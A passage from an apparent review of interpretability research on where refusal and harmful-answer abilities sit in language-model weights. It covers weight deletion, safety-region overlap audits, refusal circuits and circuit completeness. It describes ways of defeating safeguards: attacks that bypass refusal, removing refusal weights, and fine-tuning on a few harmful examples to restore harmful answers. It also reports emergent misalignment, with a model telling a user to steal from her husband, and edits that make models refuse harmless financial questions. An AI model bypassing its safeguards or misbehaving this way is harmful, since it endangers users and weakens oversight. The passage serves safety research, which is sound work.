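| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.06 |

These results come from the best of many settings, picked using the same requests, so they overstate how well the method works. On HEx-PHI, with one setting per model, the combined attack scored 0.35 on the edited Llama, compared with 0.67 before the edit. It scored 0.13 on the smaller edited Qwen and 0.46 on the larger one. Under the hardest test, the edit therefore removes about half of Llama's harmful ability and leaves a good deal of the larger Qwen's.

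Part of the much bigger drop under the bypass attack occurred because deleting the weights made the models refuse more, even under attack. Llama's refusal rate rose from 35% to 59%, by a keyword count that includes warnings. The combined attack is the better test of whether the models have lost the ability itself.

The edit also worked against other kinds of attack, though unevenly. It cut scores by more than 99% in all three models on translated requests with an added jailbreak prompt. It cut the Qwen models' scores by over 90% on very long prompts filled with examples of compliance, but Llama's score fell only from 0.43 to 0.24.

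General ability fell slightly. In a comparison of the two smaller models, TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 in Qwen. Average accuracy on a group of reasoning tasks fell by 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen. These drops are large given that only 0.0005% of the weights were involved, so the exclusion step doesn't fully protect general ability.

### Are these weights specific to harm?

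Deleting random weights, matched in number and size to the selected ones, changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. This is a weak control, because a model with billions of weights can lose almost any set this small without much effect. A stricter test was to keep the selected weights and delete the same number ranked just below them. This also reduced harmfulness, but by less than deleting the selected weights did, and the difference was largest under the combined attack and in the Qwen models. In Llama, deleting the lower-ranked weights did more damage to general ability, especially instruction following. The ranking is therefore informative, but there is no sharp boundary between the selected weights and those just below them.

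The team also tried to delete factual knowledge this way, using 1,000 TriviaQA questions. In all three models, harmful ability and factual accuracy fell roughly together. Orgad and colleagues conclude that facts aren't separable, and that separability is therefore a special property of harmful generation rather than something the method would find for any ability, though they add that other separable abilities may exist. The comparison is a little unfair because a useful harmful answer depends on factual knowledge, while a trivia answer doesn't depend on the ability to write malware. An ability such as writing poetry or translating French would make a better control.

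To test whether different harms share weights, the team selected weights using one category of harmful request, deleted them, and measured the harmfulness of the model's answers in another category. They excluded requests that belonged to both categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. In every pairing, the deletion substantially reduced harmful answers in the second category. For example, deleting weights selected for malware also reduced hate speech. The sets of weights selected for different harms overlapped more with each other than with the set selected for trivia questions.

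This is good evidence of shared weights, but those weights may not represent a concept of harm. The selection data contained only answers the model would normally refuse to give, so the shared weights could instead be tied to whatever the model has learned to refuse.

A test on harmless financial questions fits that explanation. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, and the edit extended this caution to the whole subject. Llama's refusals of harmless questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The smaller Qwen model still answered most of them at length, but it began with an apology in 73% of cases, up from none before the edit. The standard ability tests didn't detect this damage.

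### Separability during training

If the shared weights are tied to refusal, safety training should make harmful answers easier to separate. Orgad and colleagues tested this on OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from each stage of training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness within the same 0.05 accuracy budget, and the refusal rate under the bypass attack before and after deletion. All figures are percentages:

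| Checkpoint | Refusal, before | Refusal, after | Harm reduction, bypass | Harm reduction, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 8 | 37.1 | – |
| Mid-training | 45 | 13 | 46.4 | – |
| Long-context training | 50 | 58 | 70.4 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46 | 96 | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| DPO | 79 | 99 | 98.0 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87 | 99 | 99.1 | 72.8 |

Under the bypass attack, separability grows at every stage. For supervised fine-tuning, however, most of the reduction disappears when the combined attack weakens refusal. The team infers that safety training first adds a refusal gate that deletion can strengthen, and that later training, possibly DPO, concentrates the mechanism for harmful answers in fewer weights. They say identifying the cause would require a more controlled experiment.

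The second-stage result depends heavily on the accuracy budget. In an earlier version of the paper, the tightest limit was 10% of each model's own accuracy, or about 0.044 for the DPO checkpoint. At that limit, the combined-attack reductions were 29.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 36.6% after DPO and 29.3% after reinforcement learning. DPO's lead is fragile, since it shrinks from 45 points with a budget of 0.05 to 7 points with a budget of 0.044, though other details of the analysis may have changed too. With looser budgets, DPO has a clear advantage in both versions.

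Other model families give mixed support. Within the 0.05 budget and under the bypass attack, deletion reduced harmfulness by 47.5% in the base version of Llama and 92.2% in the instruction-tuned one. For Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, the reduction was 65.5% under the bypass attack but only 12.2% under the combined one. Qwen's base models were already about as separable as its tuned ones, with reductions of over 93%. The team attributes this to safety-related pretraining data, since the base models refused 40% to 48% of requests even under attack. If so, the Qwen comparison can't show that post-training caused the separation.

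How separable harmful answers are from general ability also seems to depend on model size. Under the bypass attack, the two could not be separated in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, could be separated in a 7-billion-parameter one only with a significant loss of general ability, and were most separable in the two larger models. Under the combined attack, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 on HEx-PHI, which makes it doubtful that the trend continues there.

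### Recognising and explaining harm

A model that can't write malware might still need to recognise it, for example to moderate content. The team therefore showed the edited models harmful and harmless requests and asked whether each was harmful. They also asked the models to explain why the harmful ones were dangerous, and another model graded the explanations from 1 to 5.

The edited models usually refused even to discuss the requests. Refusals to explain rose from 50% to 100% in Llama and from 1% to 99% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. The team had to bypass refusal to find out what the models could still do:

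| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanation (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Orgad and colleagues describe these abilities as nearly intact. That description fits Llama's explanations, but a model that labels a third of harmless requests as harmful would moderate poorly. Still, the results show that most of the knowledge survives. A model can lose much of its ability to write a harmful answer and still explain why the request was dangerous.

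Removing refusal damaged this understanding more. After the larger of two edits to its refusal weights, Qwen labelled only 18% of harmful requests as harmful, and its explanations became fluent but nonsensical. One explanation was that a request to pirate software was harmful because "pirate software" was ambiguous and might mean games about pirates.

The sets of weights selected for generation, refusal, explanation and recognition barely overlapped, with every Jaccard index below 0.033. Two random sets that each held 0.001% of the weights would have an index of about 0.000005, so even a very low index could be thousands of times the chance level.

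### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. One model in the study, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, told a user who was fed up with her husband to start by stealing from him. Such misbehaviour is easier to understand if many kinds of harmful text depend on the same few weights, because training that strengthens those weights for bad medical advice would also strengthen them for other harmful text.

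If this account is right, deleting the shared weights before fine-tuning should stop the misbehaviour from spreading. To test this, the team used three datasets, on bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. They took 1,000 examples from each to select weights and 5,000 for fine-tuning. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions in two formats. A reply counted as emergent misalignment only if GPT-4o judged it misaligned and coherent and a classifier found it unrelated to the fine-tuning topic. The last condition excludes, for example, bad investment tips from a model trained on risky financial advice.

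Deleting the selected weights substantially reduced emergent misalignment, whereas deleting random weights did not. It usually worked about as well when the weights were selected using a different dataset from the fine-tuning one. The edited models still learned the narrow behaviour as thoroughly as unedited ones, even on the examples used to select the weights. So the deletion seems to affect how far the behaviour spreads rather than whether the model learns it. General ability mostly survived, though deleting weights selected using the extreme-sports data noticeably reduced the smaller Qwen model's coding ability.

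These weights differ from the earlier ones. When the team deleted the weights selected from answers to harmful requests, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. The word "unified" in the paper's title therefore covers at least two mechanisms, one for complying with harmful requests and one for giving bad advice in response to harmless ones.

*Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, a draft posted online, compares activation directions extracted from six misaligned models and reports several independent directions with no shared core. This makes a single mechanism for all emergent misalignment less likely, but it doesn't contradict the deletion results, since the same weights can write to many directions.

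### Restoring harmful answers by fine-tuning

Deleting the parameters doesn't erase the model's information about poisons or fraud, so further training can make that information available for answers again. After fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples, the edited models regained part of their ability to give harmful answers. Their StrongREJECT scores were often close to those of unedited models given the same fine-tuning.

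The scores overstate the recovery. When asked to develop a tool that writes fake reviews, an unedited model produced a full specification and scored 0.95. The edited model gave the tool a name and a one-sentence description and still scored 0.81. The team therefore had another model rate how useful each reply would be to a malicious user, on a scale from 1 to 10. The median rating for unedited models was 9. Edited models were rated lower, with more replies between 1 and 4, though many were still rated above 4.

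Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the effect in the larger models. After training on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, Llama scored 0.04 on harmful requests with the edit and 0.30 without it. The scores were 0.08 and 0.20 for the smaller Qwen model, and 0.15 and 0.22 for the larger one, which has 32 billion parameters. The edit would be little use to a developer who releases the larger Qwen model's weights, because it offers so little protection after ordinary fine-tuning.

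### Two targets for the term "safety circuit"

The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how refusal and harmful generation come apart. Refusal rates are for direct requests, and the harmfulness scores use the bypass attack except in the second row, where no attack was needed:

| Refusal weights | Harmful-answer weights | Refusal rate | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 85% | 0.55 |
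| removed | intact | 11% | 0.78 |
| intact | removed | 99% | 0.04 |
| removed | removed | – | 0.35 |

Refusal and harmful answers depend on different sets of parameters, and a model can lose much of either set while the other keeps working. Both sets affect ASR, so a change in ASR alone doesn't show which one an edit reached. "Safety circuit" could refer to either set, and a search for one is unlikely to find the other. *SafeEvo*'s compliance term even steers its search away from the parameters for harmful answers, because it rewards harmful answers from the model that remains after the selected parameters are removed.

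The evidence for the harmful-answer weights also differs in kind from *SafeEvo*'s. Orgad and colleagues tested whether these weights are necessary for harmful generation. They did not claim that the weights could produce a harmful answer alone, since a few tens of thousands of scattered weights couldn't produce a sentence without the rest of the network. Even the evidence that they are necessary is partial, given the 0.35 in the last row.

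The harmful-answer weights are few, but unlike the refusal weights, they are spread over much of the network. To test this, the team deleted only the selected weights within a run of consecutive layers. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough to match the effect of deleting the whole set: layers 11 to 15 of 32 in Llama (counting from 0), 24 to 29 of 48 in the smaller Qwen model, and 40 to 46 of 64 in the larger one. For harmful answers, it took a run of 16 layers in Llama, and no run covering half the network or less was enough in either Qwen model.

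## The case that there is no single set of safety parameters

The searches described so far place refusal in different parts of the network. In this table, a dash means that the search could pick units from any layer:

| Search | Unit | Share selected | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | weight | under 3% of weights | every layer, by design |
| Qi and colleagues, dense models | weight | 1% of weights | mostly middle layers |
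| Orgad and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | weight | about 1.3% of weights | layers 11 to 15 of 32 |
| Zhao and colleagues (SN-Tune) | row or column | under 1% of weights | every layer |
| Chen and colleagues | neuron | 3% to 6% of neurons | – |
| Herring and colleagues | neuron | 0.1% of neurons | mostly late layers |
| Zhou and colleagues | attention head | 1 to 3 of 1,024 heads | – |
| *SafeSeek* | head and MLP row | 3% of heads, 0.8% of MLP rows | – |
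| *SafeEvo* | MLP row | 0.74% to 0.80% of weights | – |
| Li, Yao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | layer | 6 of 32 layers | layers 7 to 12 |
| Zong and colleagues | MLPs of four layers | about 9% of weights | layers 8 to 11 |

Some of these differences aren't contradictions. The teams studied different models, and one team can name a layer where another names weights inside it. Three of the depth ranges are also close together, between about a quarter and a half of the way through the network. But the late layers fall outside those ranges, and the reported share of weights varies from under 0.1% to about 16%. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites claims that differ even more, including one that ties safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads and another that a single neuron is enough to bypass it.

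Sceptics treat the disagreement as evidence against a single set of safety parameters. If a model had one, a good search should find it regardless of which harmful prompts the researcher uses.

### Searching with ten sets of prompts

Li, Su and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment they presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. They set three requirements for a safety region. Reliability means changing the region changes how the model answers harmful requests. Locality means the model's other abilities survive the change. Convergent identifiability means different sets of harmful prompts lead to the same region. Earlier teams had checked reliability and locality to some extent, but not convergence.

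The audit covers SNIP and Wanda (treated as one method), SN-Tune (under the name SafeNeuron), safety layers, and NLSR, which Yi and colleagues published in 2025. NLSR works on LoRA weights. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model with little compute by freezing a weight matrix and training two thin matrices whose product is added to it. NLSR trains such matrices for safety, exaggerates the result, reduces its rank and keeps the largest 20% of the entries.

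For each method, Li and colleagues assembled ten datasets of equal size: the one from the original paper and nine samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful questions and answers. A dataset had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SN-Tune and 2,000 for NLSR. Each dataset gave one region, $R_0$ to $R_9$, and the overlap is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|R_0 \cap R_1 \cap \dots \cap R_9|}{|R_0 \cup R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_9|}$$

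the number of components in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. The team then used the same method to find a utility region from ordinary instructions, removed it from all ten safety regions and measured the overlap again.

| Method | Models | Overlap | Overlap without utility region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, top 1% to 9% | 4 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda, top 1% to 9% | 4 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
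| SN-Tune | 4 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39, 0.45 | 0.08, 0.09 |
| NLSR | Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Li and colleagues call these overlaps low to moderate and conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable region.

### What a ten-way overlap of 0.28 means

A ten-way overlap is much lower than the overlap between two typical regions. Suppose ten regions have 100 weights each, of which 80 are the same in every region and 20 belong to that region alone. All ten share 80 weights out of the 280 they contain together, so the overlap is 80/280, or 0.29. Any two of them have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67. With a hundred such regions, the overlap across all of them would be 0.04, although any two would still have an overlap of 0.67.

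The figure therefore doesn't determine how large the common core is. For $n$ regions of equal size with overlap $J$, the share $f$ of each region that belongs to the core satisfies

$$\frac{nJ}{n-1+J} \;\le\; f \;\le\; \frac{nJ}{1+(n-1)J}$$

The upper limit applies when every weight outside the core is in only one region, as in the example. The lower limit applies when every such weight is in all the regions but one. With ten regions:

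| Ten-way overlap | Smallest core | Largest core |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.28 | 30% | 80% |
| 0.72 | 74% | 96% |

The regions aren't very different even with a core of 30%, because each weight outside the core is then missing from only one of them. Across all possible arrangements with a ten-way overlap of 0.28, two regions share on average at least 66% of their weights, which puts their average pairwise overlap at 0.49 or more.

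The overlap expected by chance is far lower. Two random sets that each contain a share $p$ of the weights have an expected overlap of about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.005 when $p$ is 1%. Ten random sets of that size would have almost no weights in common. So the searches agree well, apart from NLSR on Mistral, and "low to moderate" understates their agreement. Li and colleagues set the ideal overlap at exactly 1, but any search with some sampling error will fall further below that with each added dataset.

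The drop in the last column is the better argument for the sceptics. With SNIP's top 1% in Llama 2 7B, excluding the top 2% for utility cut the overlap from 0.29 to 0.18. With SN-Tune in the same model, it fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Removing the same utility region from all ten safety regions lowers the overlap only if it removes a larger share of the weights common to all ten than of their union. The weights found by all ten searches are therefore more likely than the rest to matter for ordinary tasks.

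Wanda's high overlap scores also come partly from the method itself. Wanda ranks weights partly by their size, which is the same whatever the prompts are, so two rankings would resemble each other even if the prompts had nothing in common. SNIP relies on gradients, which depend much more on the data, and its regions overlap less.

### How the region depends on the prompts

The overlap depends on which datasets are compared, which it shouldn't if the differences came only from sampling error. In Llama 3 8B, the team started with the dataset from the SN-Tune paper and added the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples one by one. The last addition lowered the overlap, measured without the utility region, by only 3.3%, so the overlap seemed to be levelling off. When they reversed the order and added the SN-Tune dataset last, the overlap fell by 23.7%, from about 0.25 to 0.19. That dataset came from a different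 source and covered slightly different subjects.

Li and colleagues then used datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or violence. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar content led to more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. The five datasets form only ten pairs, and the correlations for SNIP in Llama 2 7B could easily be due to chance. With SN-Tune, tested on twelve kinds of harm, the correlation was weak, between 0.12 and 0.28.

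Li and colleagues reproduced only the first stage of the search for safety layers. The middle layers separated harmful from harmless prompts in much the same way on all ten datasets. The second stage uses over-refusal to find where the range of layers should end. The original evaluation code wasn't available, so the team used GPT-4 as the judge after checking that it agreed closely with a person's labels, but they couldn't match the published refusal count even for the unmodified Llama 2.

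They then tried two new sets of harmless prompts. In Llama 3, where the original paper put the end of the safety layers at 12, the number of refusals peaked when the range ended at layer 13, 16 or 28. In Llama 2, the peaks were at 16, 20, 24 and 29, and they changed with the prompts. Information about harm appears in the middle of the network, but the exact boundaries of the safety layers look like a product of one dataset.

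### Different rows that produce the same refusal

Two regions can contain different parameters and still have the same function, which can't be detected by measuring their overlap. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared selection methods by setting the selected rows to zero and observing the effect. They ranked rows in every attention and MLP matrix in seven ways: at random, by average weight, by a row version of Wanda, by average activation, by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), by integrated gradients (IG), and by a consensus of LRP and IG, which are both attribution methods. LRP starts from the model's output and works backwards layer by layer, dividing the credit for the output among the units. IG adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

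The first experiment concerned general language ability. The team zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. A good ranking should leave perplexity low. They also measured stability, the correlation between a ranking based on 8 text samples and one based on 128. For Llama 3.1 8B:

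| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, by row | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 |
| consensus of LRP and IG | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most stable rankings were by far the worst. A perplexity above 130,000 is no better than picking tokens at random from the model's vocabulary. A method can therefore give the same answer every time and still be wrong, which weakens convergent identifiability as a test. For example, a search that always returned the network's largest weights would have a perfect overlap of 1. Wanda also had the highest overlap of any method in Li and colleagues' audit. Stability and accuracy don't always conflict, though, since IG was both more stable and more accurate than LRP.

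The second experiment was about refusal. Here Eswar and colleagues tried to make instruction-tuned models refuse more, by zeroing rows that push them towards compliance. They used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in each of five domains. LRP or IG estimated how strongly each row favoured words that open a helpful reply, such as "Sure", over words that open a refusal. The score of row $i$ is

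$$S_i = r(I_i^{\text{harmful}}) - r(I_i^{\text{harmless}}) - \lambda\, r(I_i^{\text{text}})$$

where $I_i$ is the row's average push towards compliance on harmful or harmless prompts, or its importance for ordinary text, and $r$ converts each value to a rank between 0 and 1 within the layer. Take a row with ranks of 0.9 on harmful prompts, 0.3 on harmless ones and 0.4 on ordinary text. With $\lambda = 0.5$ its score is 0.4. Subtracting the harmless prompts cancels whatever the row does for all requests, and the last term protects fluency.

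To check that the choice of rows mattered, and not just the choice of layers, the team zeroed random rows with the same number in every layer. They did this three times per domain. These are the refusal rates on harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B with rows chosen by LRP:

| Domain | Rows zeroed | LRP rows | Random rows, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
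| adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

The control is good, and the chosen rows outperformed it in every domain. Using the rows ranked by average activation lowered refusal of hate prompts from 49% to 12%, although the team wanted to raise it.

LRP and IG both raised refusal, but with largely different rows. The Jaccard index of their top 1% was between 0.03 and 0.06 in every model and domain. This means that 6% to 11% of each set is shared, not 3% to 6% as Eswar and colleagues say, because the index divides by the union of the two sets. That is about ten times the overlap of random sets, but still very little. In Llama 3.1 8B, LRP mostly selected rows in late layers, while IG mostly selected rows in early ones. Which method worked better also varied by model.

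Eswar and colleagues conclude from this that refusal occupies a redundant subspace in which many sets of rows are sufficient. They explicitly do not claim that any of these sets is necessary. Even so, their conclusion goes further than the experiment, because they removed rows that favour compliance. There may be many ways to make a model refuse more without there being many copies of the mechanism it normally uses to refuse.

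The edits were also imprecise. On a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 22 to 34 points after the hate and crime edits, and to nearly zero after the heaviest medical and legal ones. This imprecision could explain some of the agreement between LRP and IG, because if it's easy to push a model into refusing, many different edits will do it.

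Even with the same method, the rows changed with the kind of harm. With LRP in Qwen3 8B, the rows for hate and crime prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.45, and those for medical and legal prompts had an index of 0.29, but neither hate nor crime had an index above 0.13 with either medical or legal. This fits the finding that SNIP and Wanda regions vary with the subject of the prompts.

### Repeated searches with learned switches

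The learned-switch search finds different circuits even when it is repeated on a single model. Yu and colleagues ran it several times on the same checkpoint of Llama 3 8B, and the circuits it found had an average overlap of 0.26. If the circuits were the same size and the figure is an average over pairs, two of them shared about 41% of their rows. Random sets of 1% of the rows would have an overlap of 0.005, so the measured overlap is about fifty times what chance would produce, but the circuits still differ on most of their rows.

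Yu and colleagues see this as evidence that the model implements refusal redundantly, but the search may instead not have settled. The searches for which they list full settings were very short, so rows near the cut-off for the final circuit could easily fall on the other side of it in another run. The redundancy claim also depends on every circuit really performing refusal. But the search rewards any set of rows that makes refusal text likely, and a network that has learned to write English presumably has many such sets.

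Yu and colleagues also followed the circuit through safety training. At each of 20 checkpoints, they started the search from the previous checkpoint's circuit. The overlap between circuits from consecutive checkpoints was 0.98 at the start and fell to 0.78, and circuits found after several checkpoints had an overlap of about 0.60 with the base model's. They describe this as gradual structural drift.

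It's hard to tell how much of that drift is due to training. Starting each search from the old circuit keeps successive circuits similar, but each search can still swap rows at random, and the swaps add up. The useful control would repeat the chain of searches 20 times on a model whose weights never change. If the overlap with the first circuit also fell towards 0.60, the drift would come from the search. Yu and colleagues compare with independent searches, but those start from scratch, so they can't show how much drift builds up along a chain.

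### Different training, different mechanisms

Even a perfect search might find different regions in different models if refusal depends on how developers train it. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three copies each of the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning for the first copy, supervised fine-tuning on replies that first reason about whether the request is safe for the second, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) for the third. ORPO, like DPO, learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

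For every copy they computed the refusal direction. In all three model families, the directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-based training. Next they used activation patching to measure how much individual attention heads and MLPs contributed to refusal. A positive effect means that the component promotes refusal and a negative one that it suppresses it:

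| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| plain fine-tuning | one head in layer 30 dominates (−0.33) | similar effects in all tested components (0.24 to 0.47) |
| fine-tuning with reasoning | the MLP in layer 31 dominates (0.90) | uneven, led by the MLPs in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (0.25) |
| ORPO | spread over several MLPs | similar effects in all tested components (0.24 to 0.47) |

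Under all three kinds of training, the effect of patching a whole layer peaked late in the network. The head that dominated in the plainly fine-tuned Llama also suppressed refusal in the other two copies, though less strongly. So the approximate depth at which patching has the most effect seems more stable across kinds of training than the particular components involved.

The training data differed as well as the training objective, although Nguyen and colleagues say that only the objective varied. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so they trained the ORPO copies on a separate set of 11,179 prompts, whereas the other two methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset. The copies also differed greatly in safety. On StrongREJECT prompts, the Llama trained with plain fine-tuning had an ASR of 34%, compared with 7% for reasoning-based fine-tuning and 1% for ORPO. The copies might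 therefore look different because they contain stronger or weaker versions of the same mechanism. The difference between plain and reasoning-based fine-tuning is more convincing than the ORPO comparisons, because those two methods used the same prompts and their refusal directions differed in all three model families.

Chen and colleagues selected almost the same neurons each time they repeated their DPO training. This suggests that a particular training recipe can put safety behaviour in a consistent location, even if all recipes don't share the same one. Ordinary training may be less repeatable than their restricted version.

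### Whether safety directions differ from general ones

The drop in overlap after removing utility weights suggests that safety and general ability use many of the same weights. They might still separate by direction, as they partly did in Wei and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

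They subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get the alignment update, then used a singular value decomposition to find its largest directions. They did the same for copies they had trained only on safe replies. Let $U_k$ contain the top $k$ directions for a weight matrix, and let $P_k = U_kU_k^\top$ be the projection onto them. If these directions carry safety, further training on harmful data should affect them differently from training on harmless data.

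To find out, the team fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or on harmful answers. For each resulting update $\Delta$, they measured how much of it lay in the top directions:

$$\mathcal{E}_k = \frac{\lVert P_k \Delta \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert_F^2}$$

This ratio is the sum of the squared entries after projection, divided by the sum before. If an update has a component of 3 along the chosen directions and 4 outside them, the ratio is 9/25, or 0.36. The ratio grew steadily with $k$ and was much the same for maths and harmful updates, even when the team replaced the top directions with random ones. Harmful updates therefore don't seem to concentrate in the alignment directions.

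The directions did matter, though. When the team kept only the part of the maths update along the top directions, the model did better at maths than when they kept an equally large part along random directions. The same projection made harmful updates more harmful. So any change along these directions seems to have a large effect on behaviour, whether good or bad.

Ponkshe and colleagues then trained on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers and removed the part of the update along the top directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate and lowered accuracy less. When they compared the main directions of maths, harmful and safety updates, the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair and were sometimes the least similar.

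This is good evidence that the largest directions of an alignment update aren't specific to safety, but Ponkshe and colleagues sometimes write as if it covered every possible direction. Alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions and write in a certain style, and the largest directions may reflect that. Wei and colleagues got a better separation by first removing utility directions from the safety directions, a step Ponkshe and colleagues didn't take. The projections also tested where new training acts, not whether removing the directions makes refusal fail.

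Their result for activations needs the same care. They report that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping regions, with no distinct area for safety, but simple classifiers on single attention heads could separate harmful from harmless instructions in Llama 2. Both findings can be true because two groups of prompts can vary along the same directions and still have different averages.

### Three explanations for the disagreement

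The results could mean that no safety region exists, that a model has many interchangeable ones, or that the searches are noisy.

The random controls in the ESI and *SafeEvo* experiments show that refusal is at least partly localised in several models, because removing selected weights hurt it more than removing random ones. It is still plausible that no sizeable set of weights serves only safety. The evidence for this more modest claim includes the fall in overlap after removing utility weights, the work on subspaces, and the neurons that Chen and colleagues found to matter for both helpfulness and safety.

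The best evidence for many interchangeable regions is that LRP and IG raised refusal through mostly different rows, and *SafeEvo*'s repeated searches add some support. But the removal experiments are hard to reconcile with this idea. In the toy network with two paths, refusal survived the loss of either one. If Llama 3 8B had several independent refusal circuits, the others should have kept working after the one that *SafeEvo* found was removed, but refusal fell to zero. The circuits may all depend on the rows they share, or they may be able to produce refusal only when the rest of the MLP rows are off, and either explanation would mean that they are not spare copies of one another.

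Noise is the simplest explanation for why repeated searches on one checkpoint find different regions, and probably for much of the variation among the nine samples that Li and colleagues drew from one source. It can't explain why the regions vary with the subject of the prompts. If noise is the cause, overlap should rise as the search uses more prompts, which would be easy to check. Li and colleagues kept each method's original dataset size, so their results don't show whether it does.

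The evidence best fits a core of weights that most searches find and that also matters for general ability, surrounded by weights that change with the prompts, the method and chance. How much of the surrounding part is noise is an open question that an experiment could answer. The experiment would take two regions found with different prompts and remove, in separate tests, only the weights they share and only the weights unique to each. If removing the shared weights ends refusal and removing the others does little, the disagreement is mostly noise. If removing either region's unique weights is enough to end refusal, each search found weights that matter for refusal and that the other missed. Li and colleagues compared only which weights their regions contained, and they list the link between overlap and safety behaviour as future work.

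## Whether a circuit that passes the tests is complete

Two strong results support the view that refusal circuits are complete. When Yu and colleagues turned off every MLP row outside the circuits they had found in base models, the models still refused every harmful test prompt. Removing only the circuits almost ended refusal. *SafeEvo* therefore calls them "functionally complete". Critics can accept both results and still argue that the search missed part of the mechanism. A developer who strengthened or protected an incomplete circuit would leave out other weights that refusal also depends on.

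### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The formal criteria come from work on a much simpler behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, finishes a sentence with the right name. For example, "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". They traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads. They measured performance, $F$, as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. For the whole model, $F$ was 3.56.

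The circuit was run alone by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name appears twice but, unlike setting the outputs to zero, keeps any constant signal that later layers rely on.

Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ a set of components to remove. The three criteria are:

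- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every $K \subseteq C$.
- **Minimality:** for every component $v$ in $C$, there is some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the model, and complete if it still does so when the same components are removed from both. It is minimal if every component affects its performance, at least after some others are removed.

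For a refusal circuit, $F$ could be the refusal rate on harmful prompts. The circuit is then faithful if it refuses as often as the intact model. *SafeEvo*'s circuits refuse far more often than the intact models, so they are sufficient for refusal but not faithful.

The two usual experiments also cover very little of the completeness criterion. Running the circuit alone tests the case where $K$ is empty, and removing the circuit from the model tests the case where $K$ is all of $C$. *SafeEvo*'s Llama circuit has 10,376 rows, so there are $2^{10{,}376}$ possible choices of $K$.

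The toy network shows what those two cases can miss. In the version with neuron E, which detects harmful requests, A and B both receive E's output, and either can trigger refusal. Let $F$ be 1 if a harmful request leads to refusal and 0 if not. Suppose a search returns E and A as the circuit.

| Removed from both | Circuit (E and A) | Whole network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
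| E and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

E and A can produce refusals without B, so the set of E and A passes the isolation test. It also passes the removal test, because B gets no input once E is gone. But the set is incomplete, because removing A alone stops the proposed circuit from refusing, while the whole network still refuses through B. Adding B makes the circuit complete, and it is also minimal, since A and B each matter once the other is gone. Adding a grammar neuron would leave it complete but no longer minimal.

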